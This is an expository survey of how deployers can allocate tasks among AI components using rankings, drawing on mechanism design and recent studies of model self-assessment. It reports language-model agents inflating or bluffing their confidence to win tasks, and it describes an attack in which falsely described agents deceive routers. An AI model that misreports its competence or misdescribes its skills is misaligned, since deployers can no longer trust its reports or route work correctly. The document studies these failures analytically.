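# Allocating tasks among AI components by their rankings when their utilities cannot be observed

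## The allocation problem and what a ranking reveals

Task allocation among AI components is the problem of deciding which model, agent or subsystem gets which piece of work, or which share of a limited resource such as compute. The deployer is the person or system that decides. A component is anything the deployer can give a task to and ask about the task beforehand, such as a coding agent, one of several models behind a router, or a module in a robot's controller. Economists have long studied a similar problem called house allocation, in which, typically, a college assigns each student one dormitory room and no money changes hands. Much of that theory applies to AI components almost unchanged.

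In *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, Aldridge (2026) reviews the protocols AI agents now use to access tools, make payments and establish identity, and observes that none of them specifies who gets a scarce resource. The deployer has to supply a rule for that, and the rule needs some information as input.

Ideally, the deployer would allocate tasks using the components' utilities. A utility is a number for how much an outcome is worth to a component, given its objective. A component "prefers" one task to another if the first has the higher utility; the word implies nothing about feelings. The deployer cannot see these numbers and has only what the components report. A cardinal report gives numbers, such as confidence scores or bids, while an ordinal report gives only an order, such as task A before B before C. Chakrabarty and Swamy (2013), in *Welfare Maximization and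 Truthfulness in Mechanism Design with Ordinal Preferences*, point out that an order is easier to give, since comparing two outcomes is easier than putting a value on each. That advantage shrinks as the list grows. Aldridge, whose matching method uses weights on features of the goods, thinks AI agents can easily report a few such weights but not full rankings. She is probably right when there are ten thousand tickets to sort, but ranking a handful of tasks takes little effort.

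### Three components and three tasks

In Heo, Manjunath and Alva's version of the standard model (*Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations*, 2026), there are as many components as tasks, and each component takes one task. Component i gets utility uᵢ(a) from task a. Components are never indifferent between two tasks, so component i's utilities determine a single ranking Pᵢ, which places task a above task b if and only if uᵢ(a) > uᵢ(b).

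Suppose components X, Y and Z have to share out tasks A, B and C, with these hidden utilities, on a scale where each row adds up to 12:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Y | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Z | 3 | 7 | 2 |

A deployer who could read the table would put Y on A, Z on B and X on C, for a total of 9 + 7 + 1 = 17, which is higher than that of any other allocation.

Now the allocator cannot see the table and asks each component for a ranking instead. X and Y both report A, B, C, although Y's utility drops from 9 to 2 between A and B while X's drops only from 6 to 5. Z reports B, A, C. If X and Y swapped utilities, so that X had 9, 2, 1 and Y had 6, 5, 1, task A should go to X instead of Y, but all three rankings would stay the same.

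| Allocation | Total | Total if X and Y swap utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Y on A, Z on B, X on C | 17 | 14 |
| Y on A, X on B, Z on C | 16 | 10 |
| X on A, Z on B, Y on C | 14 | 17 |
| X on A, Y on B, Z on C | 10 | 16 |
| Z on A, X on B, Y on C | 9 | 6 |
| Z on A, Y on B, X on C | 6 | 9 |

Giving A to Y and B to Z yields 17 in one case and 14 in the other, and the deployer cannot tell from the rankings which case it is. A loss of three points is mild, but Chakrabarty and Swamy note that if utilities are unrestricted, no rule that uses only rankings can guarantee any worthwhile fraction of the best total.

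Because a ranking leaves out the sizes of the scores, it is unaffected by distortions that preserve their order. If an increasing function g is applied to all of a component's scores, the ranking stays the same, since g(uᵢ(a)) > g(uᵢ(b)) whenever uᵢ(a) > uᵢ(b). X's scores of 6, 5, 1 could become 60, 50, 10, or 36, 25, 1, or even 600, 5, 1, and X would still report A, B, C. A deployer who added up raw scores would fare worse. If X reported 60, 50, 10 and the other two reported their true scores, the highest sum would be 68, from an allocation that gives A to X and C to Y and has a true value of 14. Rankings are protected only if the same distortion applies to every task. If Z overrates itself on A alone, scoring it 8 when the true value is 3, A moves ahead of B and Z's ranking is wrong too.

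A deployer who sees only rankings loses information about strength of preference, as a lottery shows most clearly. Suppose X can choose between B for certain and an even draw among all three tasks. The draw is worth 12/3 = 4 on average and B is worth 5, so X takes B. Y has the same ranking but takes the draw, because B is worth only 2 to it. The deployer also loses the level of utility (a last-place task may be nearly as good as the first, or hopeless) and any way to compare Y's 9 with X's 6.

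### Pareto efficiency and strategyproofness

Rankings do support some judgements. An allocation μ, which gives each component i a task μᵢ, is Pareto efficient if no change could make one component better off without making another worse off. As a formula, there is no other allocation ν with

uᵢ(νᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(μᵢ) for every component i, and uⱼ(νⱼ) > uⱼ(μⱼ) for at least one component j.

If each component gets a definite task, the deployer can check Pareto efficiency from the rankings. Of the six allocations, the two that assign Z to A fail, because Z would rather have B and whichever component holds B would rather have A. The other four pass, with totals of 17, 16, 14 and 10. Pareto efficiency is therefore a weak test, since an allocation can pass it and still fall 7 points short of the maximum of 17. With lotteries, the rankings may not be enough to check efficiency. Heo and colleagues construct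 a lottery among three agents with identical rankings that meets the usual ordinal standard of efficiency, and show that under some utilities consistent with those rankings, all three agents would gain from switching to a different lottery.

The second property belongs to rules. A rule f turns the reported rankings into an allocation; fᵢ(Pᵢ, P₋ᵢ) is the task component i receives when it reports Pᵢ and the others report P₋ᵢ. The rule is strategyproof if no component can get an outcome it prefers by misreporting, whatever the others report. With Pᵢ as the component's true ranking, that is

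uᵢ(fᵢ(Pᵢ, P₋ᵢ)) ≥ uᵢ(fᵢ(P′ᵢ, P₋ᵢ)) for every component i, every alternative report P′ᵢ and every P₋ᵢ.

If the rule uses a lottery, expected utility replaces utility. A component under such a rule doesn't need to guess what the others will report.

Without lotteries, a strategyproof rule cannot take account of strength of preference, as Heo and Manjunath (2025) remark in *Ordinality in Random Allocation*. If the other components' reports are fixed, a component can get any task in some set by varying its own report. Honesty is safe only if the honest report always gets the component its favourite task in that set. The favourite depends only on the order of its preferences, so X must receive the same task whether its utilities are 6, 5, 1 or 9, 2, 1. For rules that use lotteries, Heo and Manjunath prove that with three agents a strategyproof rule must still ignore strength of preference if it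 is also efficient, mildly continuous, and "non-bossy", meaning that an agent cannot change what others get without changing what it gets itself. They leave the question open for larger groups.

This is awkward for a deployer who wants the 17. Carroll (2018), in *On mechanisms eliciting ordinal preferences*, takes it as obvious that a planner who judges outcomes by total utility should ask for cardinal information. He finds a firm case for rankings when the planner's goal depends only on the rankings and the agents may be unsure how strong their own preferences are, in ways that other agents' information could help to settle.

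### Why the deployer may be unable to use money

Economists usually get bidders to report their values honestly by making them pay for what they win. In the second-price auction that William Vickrey described in 1961, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If task A were the only thing on sale, Y would bid 9, X would bid 6 and Z would bid 3, so Y would win and pay 6. Y's own bid never affects the price Y pays, so the only effect bidding below its true value can have is to lose Y a task worth more than its price, and the only effect bidding above it can have is to win Y a task worth less.

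All of this assumes that bidders care about what they pay. A component whose objective is to finish tasks, or to score well with a grader, may not value its account balance, and then it has no reason to keep its bids low. Payment can also be ruled out for more ordinary reasons. Valenzuela-Stookey (2026), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Multi-Dimensional Allocation and the Value of Choice*, mentions school places, organ exchange, and a firm that wants to reassign tasks after a collective agreement has fixed wages.

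The deployer could allocate tasks using an artificial currency. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) starts from the classic scheme of this kind, which Hylland and Zeckhauser proposed in 1979. Every agent gets the same budget and spends it on chances of receiving the various objects, at prices that clear the market. The outcome is efficient, and no agent prefers another's lottery to its own. But the scheme requires cardinal utilities, and Heo and Manjunath point out that it does not secure truthful reports unless there are many agents, whereas the deployer has only three components.

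Still, tokens can matter to a component if its later work depends on them. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on coding agents that spend an assigned budget, describes an exchange in which three agents each declare a 120-second opening window, at prices of 250, 220 and 150, and then vote on who goes first. They agree to go in order of price. The agent that bid 150 explains that it bid low to keep budget for drafting, compiling and testing. A budget ought to work this way, but one exchange is thin evidence that components in general will economise like this.

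### Why the utilities share no unit

Even if the components reported their utilities honestly, adding 9, 7 and 1 would assume that a point of utility for Y equals a point for Z or X. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which is about an agent that weighs several moral theories, gives an example: if one theory's values are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", a plain weighted sum gives the second far too much influence.

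Simpkins and Isbell (2019) show in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* how adding up modules' values can fail when their reward scales differ. Their agent is a rabbit in a grid world with two learning modules, one rewarded for finding food and the other for avoiding a wolf. A common method adds the modules' estimated values for each action and takes the action with the highest sum. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, as if another programmer had written it on a different scale, the rabbit settled at a lower overall score. Their own method instead learns which module should decide in each situation. The rescaling did not hurt its performance, but it requires someone to write a separate reward for the agent as a whole. The experiment is a toy, but the same failure would occur wherever a deployer sums scores from separately built components, because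 components with larger numbers count for more in the sum.

The X-Y-Z example also depends on a convention, that each row adds up to 12. An equally reasonable convention sets each component's worst task at 0 and its best at 1. X's row then becomes 1, 0.8, 0; Y's becomes 1, 0.125, 0; and Z's becomes 0.2, 1, 0. With Z on B, the total is now 2 whether A goes to X or to Y, so there is no longer a case for giving A to Y, even though the components haven't changed.

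Social choice theorists have long studied this problem. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), a paper on multi-agent control, cites Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which applies when preferences are ordinal and no comparisons between individuals are available. With three or more options, no rule for combining every possible set of individual rankings into a social ranking can respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options independently of the others, and avoid a dictator. Amartya Sen showed that these limits change when some comparisons between individuals are allowed. A deployer who adds up utilities is making such comparisons, and has to decide how much a unit of one component's utility counts relative to a unit of another's.

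### Preference, competence and what the deployer wants

"Rank these tasks" is an ambiguous request. It could mean a preference ranking, which orders the tasks by how much a component would like to receive them, or a competence ranking, which orders them by how well it expects to do. These rankings can differ. For example, a component rewarded for closing tickets quickly may prefer the easy ticket even if it is the only component able to handle the hard one.

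Either the agents' preferences or their abilities may be hidden from whoever assigns the tasks. In Valenzuela-Stookey's leading example, a hospital assigning cases to doctors has estimates of how well each doctor performs on each type of case but does not know which cases the doctors prefer. In *MarketBench* (2026), which tests AI agents as bidders for tasks, the agents' abilities are hidden instead. Each agent in its model privately learns, before bidding, whether it can do the task, and the buyer gives the job to the cheapest agent that knows it can. The buyer does at least as well this way as with any routing rule in the model that ignores the agents' private knowledge.

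The information a deployer needs from the components depends on its goal. If the goal is to satisfy the components' objectives, the deployer needs their preference rankings. This goal makes sense when each component works for a different client or handles one part of a larger aim, as the food and wolf modules do. If the goal is the best output, the deployer needs to know each component's competence, and preferences matter only indirectly, for instance because they give a component an incentive to misreport. The hospital has this second kind of goal. It minimises a known social cost and treats the doctors' preferences as a constraint, because each doctor has the right to insist on the old caseload, a right few AI components have.

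The two goals coincide when a component's objective is to succeed at whatever task it gets, with success counting the same on every task. Its utility for a task is then its chance of success, so its preference ranking is also its competence ranking. If the example's numbers are read as twelfths, Y completes A with probability 9/12, and the best allocation completes 17/12, or about 1.4, tasks on average. But if success on A counts for much more than success on C, the two rankings can differ, because a component may prefer a small chance of completing A to a near-certain chance of completing C.

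A competence ranking, even an honest one, also doesn't determine which component should do which task. It compares tasks within one component, but the deployer has to compare components on one task. A component that is bad at every task still ranks one of them first. X and Y both do A better than their other tasks, so both rank it first, and their rankings don't show which of them does it better.

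Unlike preference, competence has a common unit. A 75 percent chance of success means the same for X as for Y, so the problem with utils and micro-utils does not arise. If components could and did state their chances accurately, the deployer could add up the numbers and ignore the rankings.

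## Why components' scores for themselves are unreliable

The simplest way to use stated chances is to ask each component how likely it is to succeed at a task, then give the task to the one that reports the highest number. Suppose X, Y and Z put their chances on task A at 50, 75 and 25 percent (their earlier utilities divided by 12). The router picks Y, which is the best choice for task A if the reports are accurate. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version in systems built from language models, where each agent reports a confidence score and the most confident agent speaks next.

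The rule fails if components exaggerate to win tasks. It also fails if they are honest but judge themselves badly.

### The inflation game

Suppose a component gains b > 0 whenever it gets the task, however the task turns out. (Its objective might reward activity, or the compute that comes with the job.) Component i has a true chance of success qᵢ and reports a number rᵢ between 0 and 1. The router picks the highest report and breaks ties by lottery. Component i's expected payoff is then

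b × Pr(i gets the task when it reports rᵢ).

The true chance qᵢ doesn't appear in this formula, so it doesn't affect what the component should report. If every other report is below 1, reporting 1 wins the task for certain. If k other components report 1, reporting 1 wins with probability 1/(k + 1), and any lower report wins with probability 0. Reporting 1 is therefore never worse than a lower report, and it is sometimes better.

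If all three components inflate their scores this way, the router receives three scores of 1 and picks a component at random. Task A now succeeds with probability (0.50 + 0.75 + 0.25)/3 = 0.50, down from 0.75. The scores carry no information, because a component with a 5 percent chance of success would also have reported 1. Taking 30 percentage points off every score doesn't help, because the scores stay tied. Economists call such communication "babbling". *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) traces the idea to a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which a sender's messages become less informative as the sender's aims diverge from the receiver's.

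An obvious remedy is to reward accuracy with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives a forecaster its highest expected score when it reports its true belief. One example is 1 − (r − y)², where r is the reported chance of success and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If a component's true chance of success is q and it reports r, its expected score is 1 − q(1 − r)² − (1 − q)r², which is (r − q)² less than if it had reported q.

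That is enough if the component cares only about the score. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, show that it is not enough when the report also decides who gets selected. Let η be the weight on the accuracy score, and suppose the component has to raise its report by d to get the task. Exaggerating pays whenever

b > ηd².

To take task A from an honest Y, X has to raise its report from 0.50 to just over 0.75, which incurs a penalty of about 0.0625 if η = 1. If the task is worth 0.1 to X, X gains by lying. The deployer can prevent this lie with a larger η, but for any fixed η, some components will be close enough to the cutoff to gain from a small exaggeration.

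Zhou and colleagues also study a fix that goes back to Craig Boutilier (2011). The deployer takes back from each selected component exactly what that component gained by being selected, so its accuracy score is the only thing it can still gain from. This requires payments that the component cares about and a good estimate of b. In a simulation where the deployer misjudged b by 5 percent, the basic version reached the intended allocation only about 15 percent of the time. A more elaborate version, which also charges each component for the opportunities it takes from the others, reached it 46.5 percent of the time.

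Language models inflate their scores when they are rewarded for being selected. Zhou and colleagues tested six agents, built on Qwen and DeepSeek models, on 200 web-search queries, with a router selecting two of the six for each query. They froze each agent's answer and initial confidence, then asked it to report its confidence again under various stated payoffs. When the payoff rewarded selection, reported confidence rose by 0.218 on average compared with a neutral repeat of the question, and 95.8 percent of eligible agents crossed the cutoff. Adding a proper score cut the rise to 0.070, but 51.6 percent still crossed. The experimenters told the agents the payoffs, which an ordinary router would not do, so these figures may overstate how much models inflate their scores in everyday use.

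Reputation may not keep components honest, even though a deployer will stop trusting one that keeps promising success and failing. Arghal and colleagues model a user who twice decides whether to delegate a task to an agent or do it herself. The agent earns a fee each time she delegates. She doesn't know how honest or able the agent is, and she sees how it does on a task only if she delegates it. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium of this game. If the user believed the agent was honest, she would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck, so the agent would lose nothing by bluffing and would start to do it. The proof covers only two rounds, and a deployer who watches a component over hundreds of tasks has much more evidence to judge it by.

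They then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. The model claimed high confidence on 98 percent of the tasks it would probably complete and on 56 percent of those it would probably fail, so a high score was only weak evidence that it would succeed. By their calculation, a user who took these reports at face value would lose 68 percent of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how the agent exaggerated, 71 percent of that loss would remain, because the reports no longer contained the information she needed.

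The same model was already overconfident before the game began, when it judged its own chances on real multiple-choice maths questions. It claimed 82.2 percent confidence but got 72.6 percent of the questions right, a gap of 9.6 points. The game doubled that gap to 19.2 points, and the difference between the model's average confidence on right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 points to 13.9.

### Calibration and discrimination

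So scores can be wrong even when a component has nothing to gain from inflating them. They can be wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse.

Calibration is how closely a component's stated confidence matches its success rate. A well-calibrated component completes about 70 percent of the tasks to which it gives a 70 percent chance of success. The usual measure is expected calibration error, for which the best possible score is zero. The evaluator sorts the confidence scores into bands, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of tasks in its band.

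Discrimination is the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. Below 0.5, failures tend to have higher scores than successes.

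Take two components, V and W, that each attempt ten tasks and complete five of them:

| | Score on the five successes | Score on the five failures | Mean score | Success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| W | 99% | 90% | 94.5% | 50% | 1 |

V is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding which tasks to give it. Although W is very overconfident, it scores the tasks it completes successfully differently from the ones it fails, without exception. With a record of past results, the deployer could learn that W will succeed at a task it scores 99 and fail at one it scores 90. The same correction would not help with V, because V gives every task the same score.

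Asking for a competence ranking instead of a score solves W's problem, because a ranking doesn't depend on how large the numbers are. V's problem remains, because V cannot judge how to order the tasks. A router that compares raw scores across components is exposed to both problems. If W reports 90 for a task it will fail and another component accurately reports 80, the router gives the task to W.

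### Do models know in advance what they can do?

The most direct test is in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), which reports three experiments on models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families.

The first experiment used 1,140 short Python tasks. For each task, the researchers asked the model how likely it was to write a correct solution, warning it that a wrong prediction could have very serious consequences. The model attempted the task in a separate run. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the problem before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable models were generally no better at this, although successive Claude models did improve.

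In the second experiment, overconfidence cost the models money. Barkan and colleagues offered each model 512 sequences of nine work contracts. Each contract paid $1 for correct code and charged $1 for incorrect code. For each one, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined, with its earlier contracts and their results still in view. Half the tasks came from a pool that all the originally tested models had solved and half from a pool that all of them had failed, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, the same as declining every contract. A model with perfect foresight would average 50 cents per contract offered. If anything, choosing tasks this way should have made the good contracts easier to spot.

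All the models stayed overconfident, predicting success more than half the time while failing half the tasks. Some still learned to act more carefully. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of what it was offered, and its profits rose, even though it had become no better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. The models' decisions were broadly consistent with the chances of success they stated, which suggests that those estimates, though too high, reflected whatever was guiding their choices.

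The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent fixes reported problems in real software repositories. The agents had up to 70 tool calls per task and gave a new estimate of their chance of success after each one. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the agents got to know the task. The estimate after submission distinguished solved tasks from failed ones significantly better than the first estimate for only four of the ten models. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

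Newer models have since succeeded these, so the exact size of the errors is dated. But *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also finds systematic overconfidence, and reports that agents were less well calibrated after seeing a finished solution than before starting. A deployer therefore can't count on more accurate scores from letting the components start the work first.

Training can make these scores more reliable. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that scores an agent's confidence at each step against whether the whole attempt succeeds. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, this cut expected calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail. It had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, but a deployer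 who allocates tasks beforehand doesn't need that distinction.

### What happens when a router trusts confidence

Jiang and colleagues audited a system that routes by confidence. In their main setting, three copies of gpt-oss-120b worked on 4,181 olympiad-style maths problems. In each round, every agent privately gave an answer and a confidence score, and the most confident agent then wrote a message for all to see. They repeated the audit with a second model, Gemma-4-31B, and with biology questions. The last two columns below show how often a round's chosen answer was correct, first when the router took the most confident agent's answer and then when it picked a valid answer at random.

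| Model and subject | Mean confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Most confident | Random valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, maths | 79% | 52% | 0.72 | 49.7% | 49.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, biology | 73% | 59% | 0.64 | 53.2% | 56.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B, biology | 88% | 49% | 0.54 | 39.9% | 45.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B, maths | 84% | 49% | 0.44 | 36.2% | 47.4% |

With Gemma, trusting the most confident agent was worse than picking one at random, by 5.6 points in biology and 11.2 in maths. Jiang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these gaps, but an 11-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance over about 14,000 answers.

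Calibration was easy to repair. Jiang and colleagues fitted a correction that replaces each score with the success rate typical of scores at that level, without reversing their order. On held-out maths answers from gpt-oss, expected calibration error fell from 0.278 to 0.008, while AUROC went from 0.721 to 0.720. The corrected scores closely matched actual success rates, but they were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

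In the first two rows of the table, scores with AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.64 routed no better than a lottery, probably because AUROC pools answers to different problems. A model that is confident on easy problems and doubtful on hard ones gets a good AUROC even if it can't tell which of three answers to the same problem is right, which is all that matters for routing. In the gpt-oss maths rounds that contained both right and wrong answers, right answers outscored wrong ones in about 57 percent of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win, while guessing would give 50 percent. About a third of the comparisons were ties, so the right answer scored strictly higher less than half the time. In one round, the agents answered 27, 24 and 30, and all three reported a confidence of 78. Jiang and colleagues also trained a separate predictor of correctness, which had an AUROC of 0.81 but picked a correct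 answer no more often than the raw scores did.

Routing could also have gained little in the main setting. A perfect router would have reached only 54.9 percent, because the three copies usually agreed or were all wrong. Different models would disagree more often, giving a router more chances to pick a better answer, but their scores might also be inflated by different amounts.

In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory, report a more favourable result with gpt-oss-120b on the same collection of problems. Before the model answered each problem, they asked it how likely it was to solve the problem in a single pass. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.859, based on 329 usable estimates from a test set of 423 problems. When they asked after it had answered, on nearly the full collection, the AUROC was 0.885 and the expected calibration error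 was only 0.085. So a language model can estimate its own chances well, at least on problems that range from easy to very hard.

Yang and colleagues used the model's advance estimates of its confidence to decide how to handle each problem. If the confidence was at least 70, they kept the model's direct answer. Otherwise, they sent the problem to a slower procedure in which the model corrects its own work. This method solved 78.0 percent of problems, using an average of 45,000 tokens (short chunks of text) on each. Asking the model to choose among four procedures directly solved 73.8 percent with 71,300 tokens. However, using self-correction on every problem solved 78.5 percent with 47,600 tokens, so the good advance estimates saved only about 5 percent of the tokens.

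The two results are compatible. Yang and colleagues asked one model which problems it would fail, and it could answer largely by noticing which problems were hard. Jiang and colleagues' router had to choose between agents facing the same problem, so the problem's difficulty could not guide the choice. Yang and colleagues found a similar drop when they used the model's confidence after answering to predict which of the more demanding procedures would help. Confidence predicted fairly well whether any extra effort would help, but poorly which kind would. A component's scores may therefore be a decent guide to which of its own tasks it should avoid, but still a bad way to decide whether X or Y should get task A.

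### Self-declared skills

Many systems don't collect a score for each task. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents, each agent publishes a card that describes its skills. A shared directory stores the cards, and a router finds the description that best matches the wording of each request. The directory doesn't verify the descriptions. An agent's developer writes the description once, and it in effect serves as the agent's score on every future task, so the developer has the same incentive to exaggerate.

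He, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Description Deception Attack against Task Routing in Internet of Agents*, measured how often a false description misleads a router. They added one falsely described agent to a directory of 527 real tools and gave the router 900 requests from nine fields. The router ranked the false agent first for 50 to 75 percent of the requests, depending on how it compared texts. The highest rate was 98 percent, for algebra requests under one comparison method. The requests were exam questions, and most of the genuine entries were probably not written with such questions in mind, so the false description may have had less competition than it would in a directory of real specialists.

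*Linguistic Firewall*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, reports a similar weakness. Misrepresented agents succeeded at least 67.3 percent of the time against a router that read descriptions, and about 15 percent of the time against one that used numerical representations of the agents. The rate was close to zero against the paper's own router, which ignores agents' claims and tests their abilities.

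## What a component could gain by misreporting

The inflation game assumed that a component gains some amount b from getting a task. Whether a real component gains anything, and from which tasks, depends on what its utility consists of. This also determines how it will misreport. A component that earns credit for every job has a reason to claim jobs it can't do, while one that earns credit for a clean record has a reason to deny that it can do hard ones.

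A component has no motive to misreport if its objective treats every task alike, because then uᵢ(a) = uᵢ(b) for all tasks a and b, and no report can get it anything better. It can still report a wrong ranking by mistake, because it misjudges its abilities or favours whichever task is listed first. A strategic misreport depends on the payoff, so a deployer can look for one by asking about the same task twice and changing only the stated payoff, as Zhou and colleagues did in their web-search experiment. An error that stays the same under both payoffs is probably a mistake.

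### Rewards, instructions and suppliers

One meaning of "utility" is the reward a developer used in training. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earned a high reward, so what a component gains by misreporting depends on how that reward was defined. Suppose a component has a 90 percent chance of completing an easy task and a 50 percent chance of completing a hard one. If the reward counts completed tasks, taking both earns 1.4 on average and taking only the easy one earns 0.9, so the component gains by claiming both. If the reward is the success rate, taking both earns 70 percent on average and taking only the easy one earns 90, so the component gains by understating its competence at the hard task, even if every other component would do worse at it. If the reward ignores compute use, the component gains by asking for more compute whenever more would help it at all, even if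 another component could use it much better.

A component with fixed weights receives no further reward once it is in use, so strictly speaking it gains nothing by misreporting. It will misreport to get tasks only out of habit, if similar behavior earned reward during training. A component that never had to report on tasks in training had no chance to form this habit, but a deployer who keeps training components on the results of live allocations gives them that chance.

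Utility can also come from an instruction. Suppose one agent acts for a sales department and another for a legal department, and they share a compute budget. Each agent's utility is whatever its department wants. The sales agent has a reason to overstate how much compute the sales jobs need, even though it has no reason to avoid dull work.

When instructions leave something unspecified, a model falls back on its own defaults. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investments without telling them how much risk was acceptable. All 12 were risk averse, but the most cautious penalised risk nearly four times as heavily as the least cautious. An agent could therefore rank the safe task first on behalf of a department that is willing to take risks, without any intent to deceive. The department could correct this mismatch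 by fine-tuning the agent. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned a small Llama model towards chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely.

The firm that supplies the model usually earns more when the deployer uses the model more, and if it bills by the token, it also earns more from longer outputs. Although the model answers the deployer's questions, the firm trains the model and writes the description that a router reads, and it can use either to claim more tasks and more compute.

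The supplier's interest also affects what kind of model it builds. Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, study producers who want to maximise their winrate, the chance that a user or router picks their model. The choice is noisy. If model m is worth vₘ on a task, its chance of selection is

exp(vₘ/β) / Σₖ exp(vₖ/β),

where the sum runs over all available models and a larger β means more noise. To see the problem, set β = 1 and suppose the only existing model is worth 4 on one task and 0 on another. A new producer can divide 5 points of value between the two tasks:

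| New model's value on the two tasks | Average winrate | Total value to the user | Total weighted winrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 and 0.5 | 62% | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| 0 and 5 | 51% | 8.9 | 5.0 |

The near-copy gets picked more often, although the specialist is worth almost twice as much to the user. Donahue and Raghavan show that winrate can push producers towards similar models in this way. Their remedy, in the last column, multiplies each chance of selection by the value delivered, which rewards specialising. Someone has to rate the value of the answers, which a deployer who checks finished work can often do.

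A supplier's name can affect reports even if the supplier never intended it to. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to grade text answers that all came from one model but carried different models' names. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher scores to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to answers labelled GPT-4o. OpenAI's Codex favoured the GPT-4o label on one of two datasets. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. A deployer who asks components to rate each other's work should hide the names.

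### Which tasks models choose

The remaining source of utility is a disposition to choose some tasks over others, which a model may have even if no one asked for it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 language models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each trial, a model saw two tasks, named its choice on the first line of its reply, and then had to start on that task.

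In the first experiment, models chose between a short version of a task and one exactly twice as long. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically, writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors, joke expansions of acronyms). At the same output length, models usually chose the short version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative. This gap tended to be larger in models with greater general capability. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering, and a less certain 0.58 (p = 0.10) among the nine that don't.

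In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. People on Quora had written 180 of the questions. The other 20 were "leisure" questions. To make these, Wang and colleagues let the models write about anything they liked, which mostly produced contemplative essays, and then had a language model write questions that such essays would answer. Nearly every model chose leisure questions most often, followed by requests to explain a concept or solve a technical problem. All 20 models avoided product recommendations and ethical judgments.

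Wang and colleagues measure these effects in Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings, on which a gap of d points gives the favoured option odds of 10^(d/400) to 1. Between a model's most and least favoured categories the gap was typically over 600 points, which means choosing the favourite about 97 percent of the time. A further analysis of 514 questions estimated the effect of single features with the others held constant:

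| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Implied chance of being chosen over a question without it |
|---|---|---|
| A very helpful answer is possible | +204 | 76% |
| High risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Obscenity | −463 | 7% |

The third experiment most closely resembles the problem a deployer faces. It used 180 tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, covering nine sectors of the economy. Models favoured tasks from professional, scientific and technical services and avoided those from finance, retail and, above all, real estate. To save money, the researchers cut the work off after 300 tokens, but the models weren't told this before they chose.

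If these dispositions carried over to reports, a component would probably misreport to avoid work such as the long sorting job, by ranking it last or claiming to be bad at it. But some of the choices could have other explanations. A model may choose technical work because it is good at it, in which case its choices are closer to a competence ranking. The leisure result is less reliable because a language model wrote all the leisure questions, while people wrote all the others. That model was told to imitate Quora's casual style, but the models making the choices may still have recognised something familiar in the wording. Language models also labelled the features, and they agreed with one another only moderately. All the material was in English.

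### How stable the choices are

Some apparent preferences come from the order in which the options are presented. On the GDPval tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 964 Elo points, or odds of about 257 to 1. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and removed this effect statistically, but a deployer who asks only once gets the full effect. Models that reason before answering had much smaller position effects on these tasks, averaging 101 points compared with 417 for the others.

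Buchanan and Foster gave their 12 models six consistency tests, using the same investment choices. The models had to answer with a single token and no reasoning. All 12 passed the easiest test, preferring an investment with a higher return and lower risk. Their choices also rarely went in circles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. On a scale where 1 means no circles, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857 and the others scored at least 0.957.

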